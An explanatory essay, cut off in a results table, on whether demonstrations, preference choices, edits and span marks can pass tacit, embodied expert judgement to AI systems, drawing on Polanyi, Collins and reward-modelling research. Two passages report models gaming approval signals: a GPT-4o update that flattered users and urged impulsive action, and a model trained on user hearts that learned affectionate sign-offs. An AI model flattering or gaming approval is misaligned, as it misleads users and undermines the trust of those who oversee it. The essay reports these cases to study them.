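# Whether human-in-the-loop data creation can transfer tacit, embodied judgement to AI systems

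## What is tacit, embodied judgement, and how do AI systems learn from people?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in what they do or judge but cannot fully state. Tacit judgement is embodied when it depends on having and using a body, as with touch, balance, timing or taste. Much skilled work depends on such judgement, so AI developers would like their systems to have it too. One possible way to transfer it is human-in-the-loop data creation, in which people shape the content of training data while they make it, by demonstrating a task, correcting a system's attempts, editing its text or writing their own examples. The question is whether such data can transfer tacit, embodied judgement to an AI system, including the part that the person cannot put into words.

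Medical percussion is an example of tacit, embodied judgement. A doctor lays a finger flat on the patient's chest, taps it with a finger of the other hand, and judges from the sound and feel whether air or fluid lies underneath. Textbooks describe the sounds as "resonant" or "dull". A student can learn those words quickly and still be unable to find where the fluid begins, and a doctor who can find it may have little to add to the textbook's description beyond telling the student to listen again.

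### Knowing more than one can tell

The best-known statement of the idea of tacit knowledge is from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". He had explained more fully how this is possible a few years earlier in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), which starts with the examples of cycling and swimming. A cyclist may keep her balance perfectly well with no idea, or a quite mistaken idea, of how she does it.

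Polanyi's explanation is that in any skilled act a person attends to one thing while relying on many others. The doctor attends to the patient's lung while relying on small differences in pitch, the resistance under her finger and the swing of her wrist. Polanyi called her awareness of the lung focal and her awareness of the things she relies on subsidiary. Subsidiary knowledge is tacit to the extent that a person cannot say what she is relying on.

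People can be conscious of using tacit knowledge. Polanyi gave the example of a downhill skier who is acutely conscious of steering his whole body but could not say what principles keep him upright. Some of the particulars can also be identified. Motion studies pick out some of the movements in a skill, and this helps in training. But Polanyi thought such studies were always incomplete, because the learner also has to discover the knack of putting the movements together. Paying attention to the parts also disrupts the work while it is going on. For example, a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball loses the stroke. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to collect expertise by asking experts to describe what they are doing as they do it.

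Recognition works in much the same way as physical skill. Polanyi's example was Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated over photographs of Gold, his suspected accomplice, and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking. Presumably Fuchs relied partly on clues in Gold's movement, which the photographs left out. Training data can similarly look complete to the person who recorded it but lack the clues the expert relied on.

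Polanyi argued that people can teach a skill without being able to put all of it into words. The teacher mostly points at instances, and the pupil has to work out what they have in common. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not say. This is close to learning from examples, although Polanyi had in mind a pupil who makes an intelligent effort to understand.

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and argued that knowing how cannot be defined in terms of knowing that. He gave the example of a chess player who memorises every rule and maxim a better player can offer and recites them on demand, but still plays stupidly, because applying a maxim well is itself know-how.

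### Collins's three kinds

People fail to put their knowledge into words for different reasons, and the reason matters when transferring that knowledge to a machine. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but it goes unsaid because someone is keeping a secret or an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear. Collins found a lot of it in the 1970s when he studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. The scientists who succeeded had all talked to people who knew how; none had relied on written sources alone. One electrical lead had to be short because its inductance mattered. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical article on Collins's work, early builders did not necessarily know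 this, but they copied designs in which the lead happened to be short, and their lasers worked. The article questions whether this counts as tacit *knowledge*, since nobody seems to have known anything about the lead. That is a fair objection to the word, but the case is still relevant here because copying passed on a feature that neither side could have named.

Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which is roughly how long a sapphire crystal rings after a knock. Western groups didn't repeat the result until about twenty years later, in 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least part of the delay to know-how that had not reached the Western groups.

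Somatic tacit knowledge has to do with human bodies and brains. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle. According to Polanyi's formula, a rider travelling at speed v must correct a tilt of angle α by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No cyclist could calculate this in time, but a robot with fast enough reactions might be able to ride using the formula. Collins concluded that people can in principle make somatic knowledge explicit, even though the rider cannot use the result.

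Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living in that society. The publisher's summary of Collins's book gives as examples the rules of language and the knowledge, beyond balance, that a cyclist needs to ride through traffic. Collins's own example is a master baker. Engineers can mechanise much of what the baker does, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people in that place expect of bread. He held that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allowed that some genius might explain the social tomorrow.

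The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together. When a reviewer offered the skill of a master craftsman as an example of relational knowledge, Collins objected that no craft is an example of one kind only. Percussion involves all three. How firmly to press the lower finger is relational knowledge, which a teacher may forget to mention. The tap and the feel of the chest wall are somatic. How doubtful a sound has to be before the doctor orders a scan depends at least partly on what the profession and its patients regard as reasonable care, which is collective. Because a system may learn the sound without learning the threshold for a scan, it makes little sense to ask only whether it has learned "percussion".

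*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* identifies a real weakness in this scheme, where Collins shifts from describing what a person knows to describing what a task involves. If a robot rides a bicycle by following the formula, the task has become explicit in some sense, but a human cyclist's knowledge has not changed. Soler and Zwart (2015), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, recommended that anyone who describes knowledge as tacit or explicit should say for whom and when. This advice also applies to AI, since something may be tacit for a doctor today even though an analyst with a thousand recordings could describe it.

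### From written rules to examples

In the 1970s and 1980s, the usual way to put expertise into a computer was to build an expert system, a program that applies a long list of IF–THEN rules. A programmer interviewed a specialist, wrote down the specialist's rules, ran the program on some cases and came back to ask about the ones it got wrong. The interviews were the bottleneck. Specialists could recite the textbook rules, but those rules did not reproduce their own decisions. When the programmer pressed them for the rest, they might have nothing to add, or might give a rule they did not follow. A wrong rule is probably worse than no rule, because it looks just like a right one on paper. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) calls the same obstacle in organisations today the "articulation bottleneck".

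Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, concluded from this that machines cannot behave as experts do. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* summarises his reasoning as being that machines follow rules, and no expert can say what the rules are, if there are any. Dreyfus extended the argument to machines that learn from feedback, because he thought expertise was too deeply embodied.

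There is some disagreement about why the rules are so hard to write. One explanation is that there are too many of them. If a judgement rests on ten cues, each with five grades, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million, which is too many to cover in interviews. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) rejects this explanation and argues that the problem is structural, because IF–THEN rules are discrete, while many quantities in skilled action vary continuously and depend on each other, so no number of rules would be enough. This seems right about IF–THEN rules but too strong as a claim about everything people can write down, since Polanyi's one-line formula for balancing a bicycle is continuous.

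The usual name for this practical problem, Polanyi's paradox, comes from the economist David Autor's 2014 paper "Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth". People carry out many tasks easily without being able to state the rules they follow, so a programmer has no rules to write into code. Machine learning seemed to offer a way round this, because nobody has to state a rule for telling faces apart if a computer can learn from many photographs labelled with names. The expert only has to do the task, or judge it, while somebody keeps a record.

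This avoids the interview but not the problem that Fuchs had with the photographs, since a computer cannot detect a clue that is missing from the record.

### How a model learns from people

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one on percussion, a hospital might record ten thousand taps and label each recording "fluid" or "no fluid". The model takes in a recording and outputs a probability that fluid is present. The training program calculates the error between that probability and the label, then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the model may do well on recordings it wasn't trained on, even though nobody has written a rule for detecting fluid.

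What the model learns depends on where its labels come from. If they are the doctor's verdicts, it learns to reproduce those verdicts, including the mistakes, whereas if they come from a later scan, it learns to predict fluid. Either model could fairly be called a percussion system, although only the first learns from a person's judgement.

Language models learn in the same way, with text in place of sound. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. If the model gave that token 10%, the error is about 2.3; at 50% it is about 0.7. Developers first train the model this way on an enormous quantity of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. This data may be demonstrations, which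 are full examples of the task done by people for the model to imitate, such as a well-written answer to a patient's question. In robotics, the recorded examples are movements. Training any system to reproduce what people did in recorded situations is called imitation learning.

Demonstrations are slow to make, and sometimes a person can recognise a good answer without being able to produce one. Developers therefore also collect preference pairs. An annotator, someone paid to label, compare, correct or write training examples, reads two outputs for the same request and records which is better. From many such pairs the developers train a reward model, a second model that takes in an output and gives it a score *r*. The usual assumption is that the probability of a person preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

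P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that an annotator prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. Annotators need not give reasons, which makes the method attractive for tacit judgement. But the reward model then has to infer from the choices alone whether people liked an answer for its accuracy or its length.

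Preference tuning then uses the choices to adjust the language model. In one version, the language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model is only an approximation and the language model can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Other methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one.

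### Three meanings of "alignment with people"

Researchers who test whether this has worked often report that a model has become better "aligned" with people. They may mean any of three things, and results for one do not apply to the others.

Sometimes researchers mean that people prefer the model's outputs. Readers compare answers from two models without knowing which is which, and the researchers count how often each model wins. But people can like a fluent, flattering answer that is wrong.

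In other studies, the model predicts people's judgements. The researchers hold back some human verdicts, such as on the quality of a story or whether an action was wrong, and check how often the model's verdicts match. This is the most direct of the three tests for tacit judgement, because people can give a verdict without explaining it. But people disagree, so a study has to specify whose verdicts it used. An average over a thousand strangers may not match any one person's judgement, including an expert's.

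The most demanding meaning is that the model acts on people's values. A model might accurately predict that people would condemn a lie, and then tell it anyway. Tests therefore have to make the model act, preferably in a situation where following the value means giving something up. A medical system would have to ask for a scan when a patient's chest sounds are ambiguous, even if the patient is tired and wants to hear that everything is fine. It would not be enough for patients to enjoy its explanations, or for it to predict what a careful doctor would conclude from the chest sounds.

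## How does building training data with people differ from having them approve or reject outputs?

People can contribute to training data by tapping a thumbs-up button, writing whole examples, or in several ways in between. Language model developers mostly ask people to pick the better of two outputs. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 141 papers on human feedback and argued that such comparisons are a very limited form of feedback.

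The two methods differ in how much the person supplies. Suppose a doctor is helping to train a language model that answers patients' messages, and a patient writes that he has had a cough for three weeks. The doctor thinks a good reply would begin by asking what the patient is worried about, but the model nearly always begins by listing possible causes.

### Approving, choosing and rating

The doctor gives an approval signal by reading one finished reply and tapping thumbs up or thumbs down. The record consists of the conversation, the reply and a 1 or a 0. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people could add to replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages got one. The researchers put together a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict the probability that a reply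 would get one. Further training then made high-scoring replies more likely. In this data, a 0 from someone who disliked the reply looks the same as a 0 from someone who never taps hearts.

For a preference pair, the doctor reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) describe each record as a prompt, two responses and a label for the winner. ChatGPT sometimes asks ordinary users to make this choice. They know best what they were asking for, but some click at random. Paid annotators are easier to check. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, three to five people judged each pair independently.

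The formula in the previous section that connects choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Another way to write it is:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

As in next-token training, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which here is the annotator's choice. Suppose the reward model scores reply A at 1 and reply B at 2, and the doctor prefers A. The model gave her choice a probability of 27%, so the error is about 1.31, and training raises A's score and lowers B's. If A had been one point ahead, the error would have been 0.31 and training would have adjusted the scores about a third as much.

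A pair shows only that one reply is better than the other, because only the difference between the scores counts. Both replies to the man with the cough may leave out the question the doctor wanted, but she still has to pick one.

A rating can show that both replies are poor. The doctor gives each reply a number, say from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the reward model learns to predict it. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that preferences arguably contain less information than ratings, since anyone who has the ratings can work out the preferences. But people disagree about ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024), another public dataset, dropped about 10% of its samples because the annotators' helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart. This removes careless ratings, but also cases in which one annotator noticed something the others missed, which may be the most valuable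 ones for anyone trying to collect tacit judgement.

### Commenting and editing

In span feedback, the doctor highlights a particular passage and marks it as good or bad, and the record includes where the passage starts and ends. Training can then reward or penalise those words instead of spreading one score over the whole reply. This is useful when a 300-word reply contains one false sentence, but less useful in the case of the man with the cough, where the fault is an omission and there is no passage to highlight.

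A written critique can mention what a response leaves out. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators read a response and wrote two to ten sentences about it, starting with a fixed phrase about how helpful it was. The researchers then trained a model to write similar critiques of new responses. The model imitates the critic, but can only imitate what the critic managed to put into words.

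The doctor can instead edit the model's reply, inserting the question without explaining why it belongs there. The record then contains the original and edited replies, and training makes the edited version more likely given the original. In HelpSteer3, a separate group of annotators edited the responses using the critiques, and the researchers trained a second model to do the same.

The researchers counted an edit as bad if the editor had followed their own opinion instead of the critiques, and used such edits as examples of what to avoid. Their reason was practical. Bad edits tended to shorten the response, and the researchers suspected that people were deleting text because that is easier than writing it. But under this rule, the edits mostly teach a model to carry out criticisms that someone has already put into words. An editor who improved a response without being able to say why would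 have broken the rule.

### Taking over, demonstrating and writing new examples

In an intervention, the person watches the system act and steps in. Someone might push a robot arm away from the edge of a table, or press the stop button. The record includes what the robot was doing, when the person stepped in, and what they changed. Developers can add the corrected actions to the data for imitation learning, or use the correction to work out what the person wants. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a method that extends a push at one moment into a smooth change to the robot's whole path, and treats the new path as better than the paths that other pushes would have led to. Interventions cover situations that the system got itself into, which a person might never have thought to demonstrate.

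A person giving a demonstration starts with only the task. The doctor reads the patient's message and writes the whole reply, beginning with her question. Fine-tuning then makes each token she wrote more likely. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, note that robot demonstrations contain information about the style and timing of movement that is hard to get from comparisons.

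Demonstrations have their own problems. A person may be unable to steer a robot with many joints well enough to show what they mean, and an imitating robot's small errors can add up until it reaches situations nobody demonstrated. People may also not want a robot to behave as they do. Bıyık and colleagues cite work suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

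Finally, the person can write new examples, supplying both the situation and the response. The doctor might remember patients who mentioned their most important symptom in passing at the end of a long message, and write twenty such messages with her replies. The records and the training step look the same as they do for demonstrations, but she decides which situations the data covers. People who judge or demonstrate usually work on prompts that someone else picked.

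Developers combine the two methods. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company fine-tunes its ChatGPT models on ideal responses from people or existing models, then trains them further on several reward signals, including whether users like the answers.

### How many bits a choice can convey

There is an upper limit on how much a choice can convey. When a person picks one of N outputs, there are only N possible records. If their probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the average information in the choice, in bits, is:

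H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_N log₂ p_N)

A choice among N replies conveys at most log₂ N bits of information, and it reaches that maximum when all N choices are equally likely. Choosing between two replies conveys at most 1 bit, and choosing among four conveys at most 2. A doctor would have to read 1,024 replies to convey 10 bits with one choice. A rating on a five-point scale conveys at most about 2.3 bits.

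Predictable choices convey less information. If someone could have guessed the doctor's choice with 90% confidence, it conveys 0.47 bits on average. If 0.1% of messages get hearts, knowing whether a message got one provides about 0.01 bits on average.

Written text can hold much more information than a comparison between two outputs. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the maximum at about 16 bits per token, falling to perhaps 3 bits once a model has learned to predict most of what comes next. At 3 bits per token, a 200-token reply from the doctor would hold 600 bits, the same amount as 600 perfectly informative comparisons.

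Most of those 600 bits probably have little to do with her judgement, since they also cover her greeting, her spelling and the order in which she lists the causes of a cough. Wang and colleagues had a version of this problem when a model they trained on edits often returned the original response unchanged. They suspected that, because the editors had kept most of the text, the model could predict most tokens correctly just by copying. To correct this, they added preference pairs in which a good edit beat an unedited copy. Each pair adds at most one bit of human choice, but that bit is about what they wanted the model to learn.

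Some choices also provide less information than the formula suggests. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car learning how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether she prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph splits the range in half, so in theory her answer provides a full bit. In practice she cannot tell the two speeds apart, so her answer is random.

A few bits may even be more useful than many. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative paper, argues that learning to predict every token spreads a model's training over countless incidental details, while a reward for success concerns only the task. Reward training can work with very little information. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, researchers trained a language model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each.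 At one bit per attempt, that is 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. However, each of those bits records only whether a maths answer was right, whereas a thumbs up from a patient may mean that the reply was accurate, kind or short.

### A quality the model rarely shows

People can only approve or choose what the model has already produced, and the qualities they most want to add are often ones it rarely shows. This is a more serious weakness of approving and choosing than the bit limit.

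Suppose the model asks patients what they are worried about in 1 of every 1,000 replies. The probability that at least one of two replies contains the question is 1 − 0.999², or about 0.2%. If the doctor compares 1,000 pairs, she can expect to see the question in about two of them. In the rest, she has to choose based on something else, such as a clearer list or a warmer tone, and the reward model learns from those choices. Even in those two pairs, she may have to choose the other reply because the one with the question gets a drug name wrong.

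If she edits the replies or writes her own, she can put the question into every one. If an edit takes ten times as long as a comparison, she could edit 100 replies in the time it takes to compare 1,000 pairs, and the developers would have 100 examples of the question instead of about two.

The usual counterargument is that sampling many outputs is easy and that repeated selection can make rare behaviour common. If the model writes 3,000 replies, there is a 95% chance that at least one contains the question. The doctor won't read 3,000 replies, but a reward model can score them all. Developers can also repeat the process. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the standard loop, in which people compare recent outputs, and developers refit the reward model and use it to train the system.

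The share of replies that contain the question can grow quickly. Suppose that in each round the developers sample four replies to every message, keep one that contains the question if any does, and train the model until it asks the question as often as the kept replies do. Each round then raises the share from p to 1 − (1 − p)⁴. A share that starts at 0.1% rises to 0.4%, 1.6%, 6.2%, 23%, 64% and 98% over six rounds.

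This arithmetic is correct, but it assumes something recognises the question every time it appears. A reward model trained on the doctor's 1,000 pairs has only about two examples of it. The model might still recognise the question's value, since developers usually build reward models from language models trained on a great deal of text, probably including advice on how to talk to patients. This seems much less likely for a quality that people rarely write about.

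Selection also amplifies whatever the reward model scores highly. Han and colleagues used repeated rounds of best-of-four selection, and when they optimised too hard for hearts from users, the model started closing its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often left a heart as they ended a conversation on a good note, so goodbyes predicted hearts well.

In practice, the two approaches work best together. A comparison between two replies can help teach the model to ask the question only if exactly one of them contains it. If the model asks the question with probability p, the chance of this is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.2% when it asks in 1 of 1,000 replies and 32% when it asks in one of five. If demonstrations could raise the rate that far, each later comparison would be about 160 times as likely to be useful. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues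 more generally that rewards are not much use until a model succeeds some of the time, so developers first train it on examples of the behaviour they want.

Jeon and colleagues found the same order in a simulation, where demonstrations were the most informative at the start and comparisons became more informative later. The simulated teachers were programs finding routes across a coloured grid, so this is weak evidence about human teachers. However, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found in simulations that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when the demonstrator was bad enough at the task. This probably applies to many people with good taste, such as a food critic who can tell which of two sauces is better but cannot cook either.

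### Treating every input as a choice

Jeon and colleagues proposed a single way to interpret all these forms of input, which they called reward-rational choice. It treats whatever a person does as a choice among alternatives, and that choice as evidence about what they want. To use it, a developer has to specify the options the person had and what each option means for the system's behaviour.

| What the person does | Options | What each option stands for |
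|---|---|---|
| Compares two outputs | The two outputs | The output itself |
| Rewards or punishes | Reward; punish | What the robot did; what the person had expected it to do |
| Presses the off switch | Press; leave alone | Stopping there; carrying on |
| Pushes a robot arm | Every possible push | The robot's path after that push |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction they might have given | All the behaviours that fit the instruction |
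| Demonstrates a task | Every possible way of doing it | That way of doing it |

The probability that the person picks option c is then:

P(c) = e^(β·r(c)) / Σ e^(β·r(c′))

In this formula, r(c) is the score of the behaviour that c stands for, and the sum runs over all the options c′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks high-scoring options. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing the highest-scoring one. With two outputs and β equal to 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

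The system starts with many candidate scoring rules and shifts its belief towards those that make the person's choice likely. If someone rushes to switch off a robot, for example, the rules that gave a high score to letting it carry on become less likely. In this framework, a good demonstration is so informative because it counts as a choice among an enormous number of options, N, so log₂ N is large.

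Like preference pairs, reward-rational choice does not require the doctor to give reasons. But it assumes that her wishes can be expressed as a single score, that she picks higher-scoring options more often, and that her mistakes are random and rarer when they are more serious. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) adds that training on preferences generally assumes people choose in line with their long-term aims.

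Real mistakes are often systematic. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) mentions, for instance, that people may give too much weight to what they saw most recently. More data from the same people won't average this out. Ghosal and colleagues found that estimating β from a small calibration task helps even when the mistakes are systematic, and that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes weighting each choice by how rational the annotator was likely to be when making it.

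A harder problem is knowing what options the person had. The developer knows them for a comparison but mostly has to guess them for a demonstration. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice a cheaper, bigger one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more for fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, a wrong guess about the options often made no difference to how well the robot acted, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. The risk seems particularly serious for expert judgement, because experts often cannot say which alternatives they considered. A doctor who doesn't order a scan may have judged it unnecessary, or the scanner may have been broken.

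### When users approved of flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had become noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI reported that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

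Unsurprisingly, people's approval did not match their wishes here. Someone may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant, and tap thumbs up, without wanting an assistant that praises every business plan. The thumbs up records how one reply felt at the time, so it may not reflect their wish for an assistant that gives honest advice over months.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much the thumbs data contributed. Han and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, training three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts. In a live test, the version with the most weight got 28% more hearts than the version with none. It also scored worse on helpfulness and safety, according to separate reward models, which shows that training for approval can make a model worse in ways that approval doesn't measure. Hearts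 still have some value, since new users who gave more of them were somewhat more likely to keep using the chatbot.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But some of its expert testers, who had long experience of how the model was supposed to behave, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had noticed something that had not shown up in any of the company's measurements, though they could not yet say exactly what it was. OpenAI went with the users' approval, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking launches based on such impressions, even when the numbers look good.

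## Do language models learn more when people mark, edit or explain than when they only choose?

Developers have combined choices with richer input for years. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators wrote demonstrations and ranked the model's outputs. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested several reward models that score the parts of an answer for different kinds of fault, instead of giving the whole answer one score. They carefully controlled the quality of their annotators' feedback and warned that feedback from the public would be messier. Each new task also needs its own list of faults.

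Later experiments have compared marks, edits and written reasons with plain choices more directly. The richer input usually did better, but in most cases the researchers also changed something else, so working out what helped takes some care.

### Marking the passages people dislike

The most complete comparison is in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave annotators pairs of responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Each pair answered a difficult request about a document, such as to design a staff training programme based on a restaurant review. Annotators highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then picked the better response. The list had 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as being too wordy or ignoring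 the instructions. It came from a pilot study in which three other annotators explained their marks in their own words.

Across 277 responses, the annotators marked 1,303 passages they disliked and only 145 they liked. The same Llama model then rewrote each response, fixing one disliked passage at a time from left to right. A response with five disliked passages therefore had six versions, counting the original. The researchers trained copies of Llama on different pairs taken from this material, and four people compared the results.

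| Training data | Pairs | Elo score from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | – | 1383 |
| Final rewrites, as demonstrations only | – | 1377 |
| Two responses and the annotator's choice | 277 | 1465 |
| Original and version with the first passage fixed | 277 | 1525 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Each version and the next (sample) | 277 | 1620 |
| Each version and the next (all) | 1,303 | 1634 |

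Elo is a rating scale best known from chess. A model rated d points above another should win a comparison with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. The best model should therefore beat the one trained on ordinary preference pairs 73% of the time, and the preference-pair model should beat the original 62% of the time.

The extra work added only 9% to the time annotators spent on each pair of responses, which rose from 419 seconds for choosing alone to 455 seconds for everything. This is probably because choosing already required them to read both long responses and look for faults.

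The human judges' scores are imprecise because four judges made 263 comparisons on only 40 prompts. The 95% interval for the gap between the best model and the preference-pair model runs from 4 to 247 points, which means the best model would win between 51% and 81% of the time. An automated judge made 2,898 comparisons and put the gap at 253 points, with an interval of 207 to 291. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although these are a model's judgements, not people's. The human scores are too imprecise to show which of the three best methods is better, or whether any of them beats the model trained on first fixes.

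The training methods also differed. For the rewritten pairs, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the final rewrites, then used a form of preference tuning suited to nearly identical pairs. The model trained on ordinary choices got neither. The comparison was fairer than this suggests, because the researchers tried several forms of preference tuning on each kind of data and kept whichever did best on separate validation data. Fine-tuning on the rewrites didn't improve the score by itself, but the experiment can't rule out that it helped in combination with the later training. We also don't know whether the method would improve a leading model, which makes fewer of the mistakes that Llama-3.1-8B makes.

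The annotators often disagreed. When they chose the better response, their agreement was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much, because nobody had asked the annotators to mark every fault, and they might well have accepted each other's marks. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask the annotators whether they would. A narrower instruction seems to produce more agreement. In *onPanda*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four annotators to find the first thing wrong with each of 21 image descriptions. Pairs of annotators picked exactly the same place 31% of the time, against 0.2% by chance.

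For tacit judgement, the most important limitation is that the annotators gave reasons as well as marks. When Llama rewrote a passage, it had the annotator's reason for marking it, such as that it was wordy or one-sided. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest an experiment in which annotators would only highlight passages and the model would have to infer what was wrong, but they haven't run it. That would be a much better test of whether a model can learn from someone who can point to a fault but can't describe it.

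### Three uses for one edit

Someone who edits a response can fix a fault without describing it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies the edits people make for their own purposes, such as fixing an email that an AI assistant has drafted. Developers don't have to pay for these edits, and each one can serve as three kinds of training data.

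Suppose a model drafts a 100-word reply to the man with the cough from the previous section, and the doctor adds a 12-word question about what worries him. Developers can use her edited reply as a demonstration, or pair it with the original draft and mark the edited version as preferred. They can also turn the amount of editing into a penalty, here 12 added words divided by 100, or 0.12. A second model learns to predict this penalty for any draft, and developers then train the language model towards drafts that people would leave unedited.

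The best way to use her edit depends on how thorough it is. If she is in a hurry, she may add her question but leave in a rambling list of possible causes. Training on her version as a demonstration then teaches the model to write the list too. Training on the preference pair mostly teaches it to ask the question, because the list is in both versions. The size of the edit shows only that the draft was slightly wrong, much as a rating would.

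Misra and colleagues worked this out mathematically. They assumed that people's edits tend to go in the right direction, in the following sense:

P(person changes A to B) / P(person changes B to A) = P\*(B) / P\*(A)

P\* is the probability that an ideal assistant would write a given reply. The derivation assumes, for example, that if the ideal assistant would write B four times as often as A, a person is four times as likely to change A into B as B into A. Under this assumption, pairs made from edits obey the Bradley–Terry formula, which justifies using ordinary preference tuning on them.

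They also assumed that the probability of a person editing a draft into the best reply is always at least γ. They proved that training on edits as demonstrations can leave an error of up to the order of (1 − γ)D, where D is the distance between the original model and the ideal one. More edits don't remove this error. If γ is 0.9, a tenth of the original distance may remain, and if γ is 0.2, four fifths may. Preference tuning and learning from cost don't have this lasting error. But the number of edits preference tuning needs depends on how well the data covers the replies the trained model might write. Learning from cost works best when the cost is simple to predict and the original model already writes close to the ideal reply fairly often.

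The assumption about direction seems reasonable for a doctor who has to send the reply under her own name, but less so for paid editors, some of whom seem to have taken shortcuts on *HelpSteer3*.

To test the theory, the researchers had Qwen 3 32B, an open model, play a user with hidden preferences about summaries or emails, such as "structured, straight to the points, respectful". A thorough user edited for every preference, and a hurried one for only some. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 10,000 or 20,000 of these edits and measured how much a thorough user still had to change its drafts. A score of 1 means the number of changes equalled the length of the draft.

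| Training | Summaries, thorough user's edits | Summaries, hurried user's edits | Emails, thorough user's edits | Emails, hurried user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Trying each trained model and favouring the best | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

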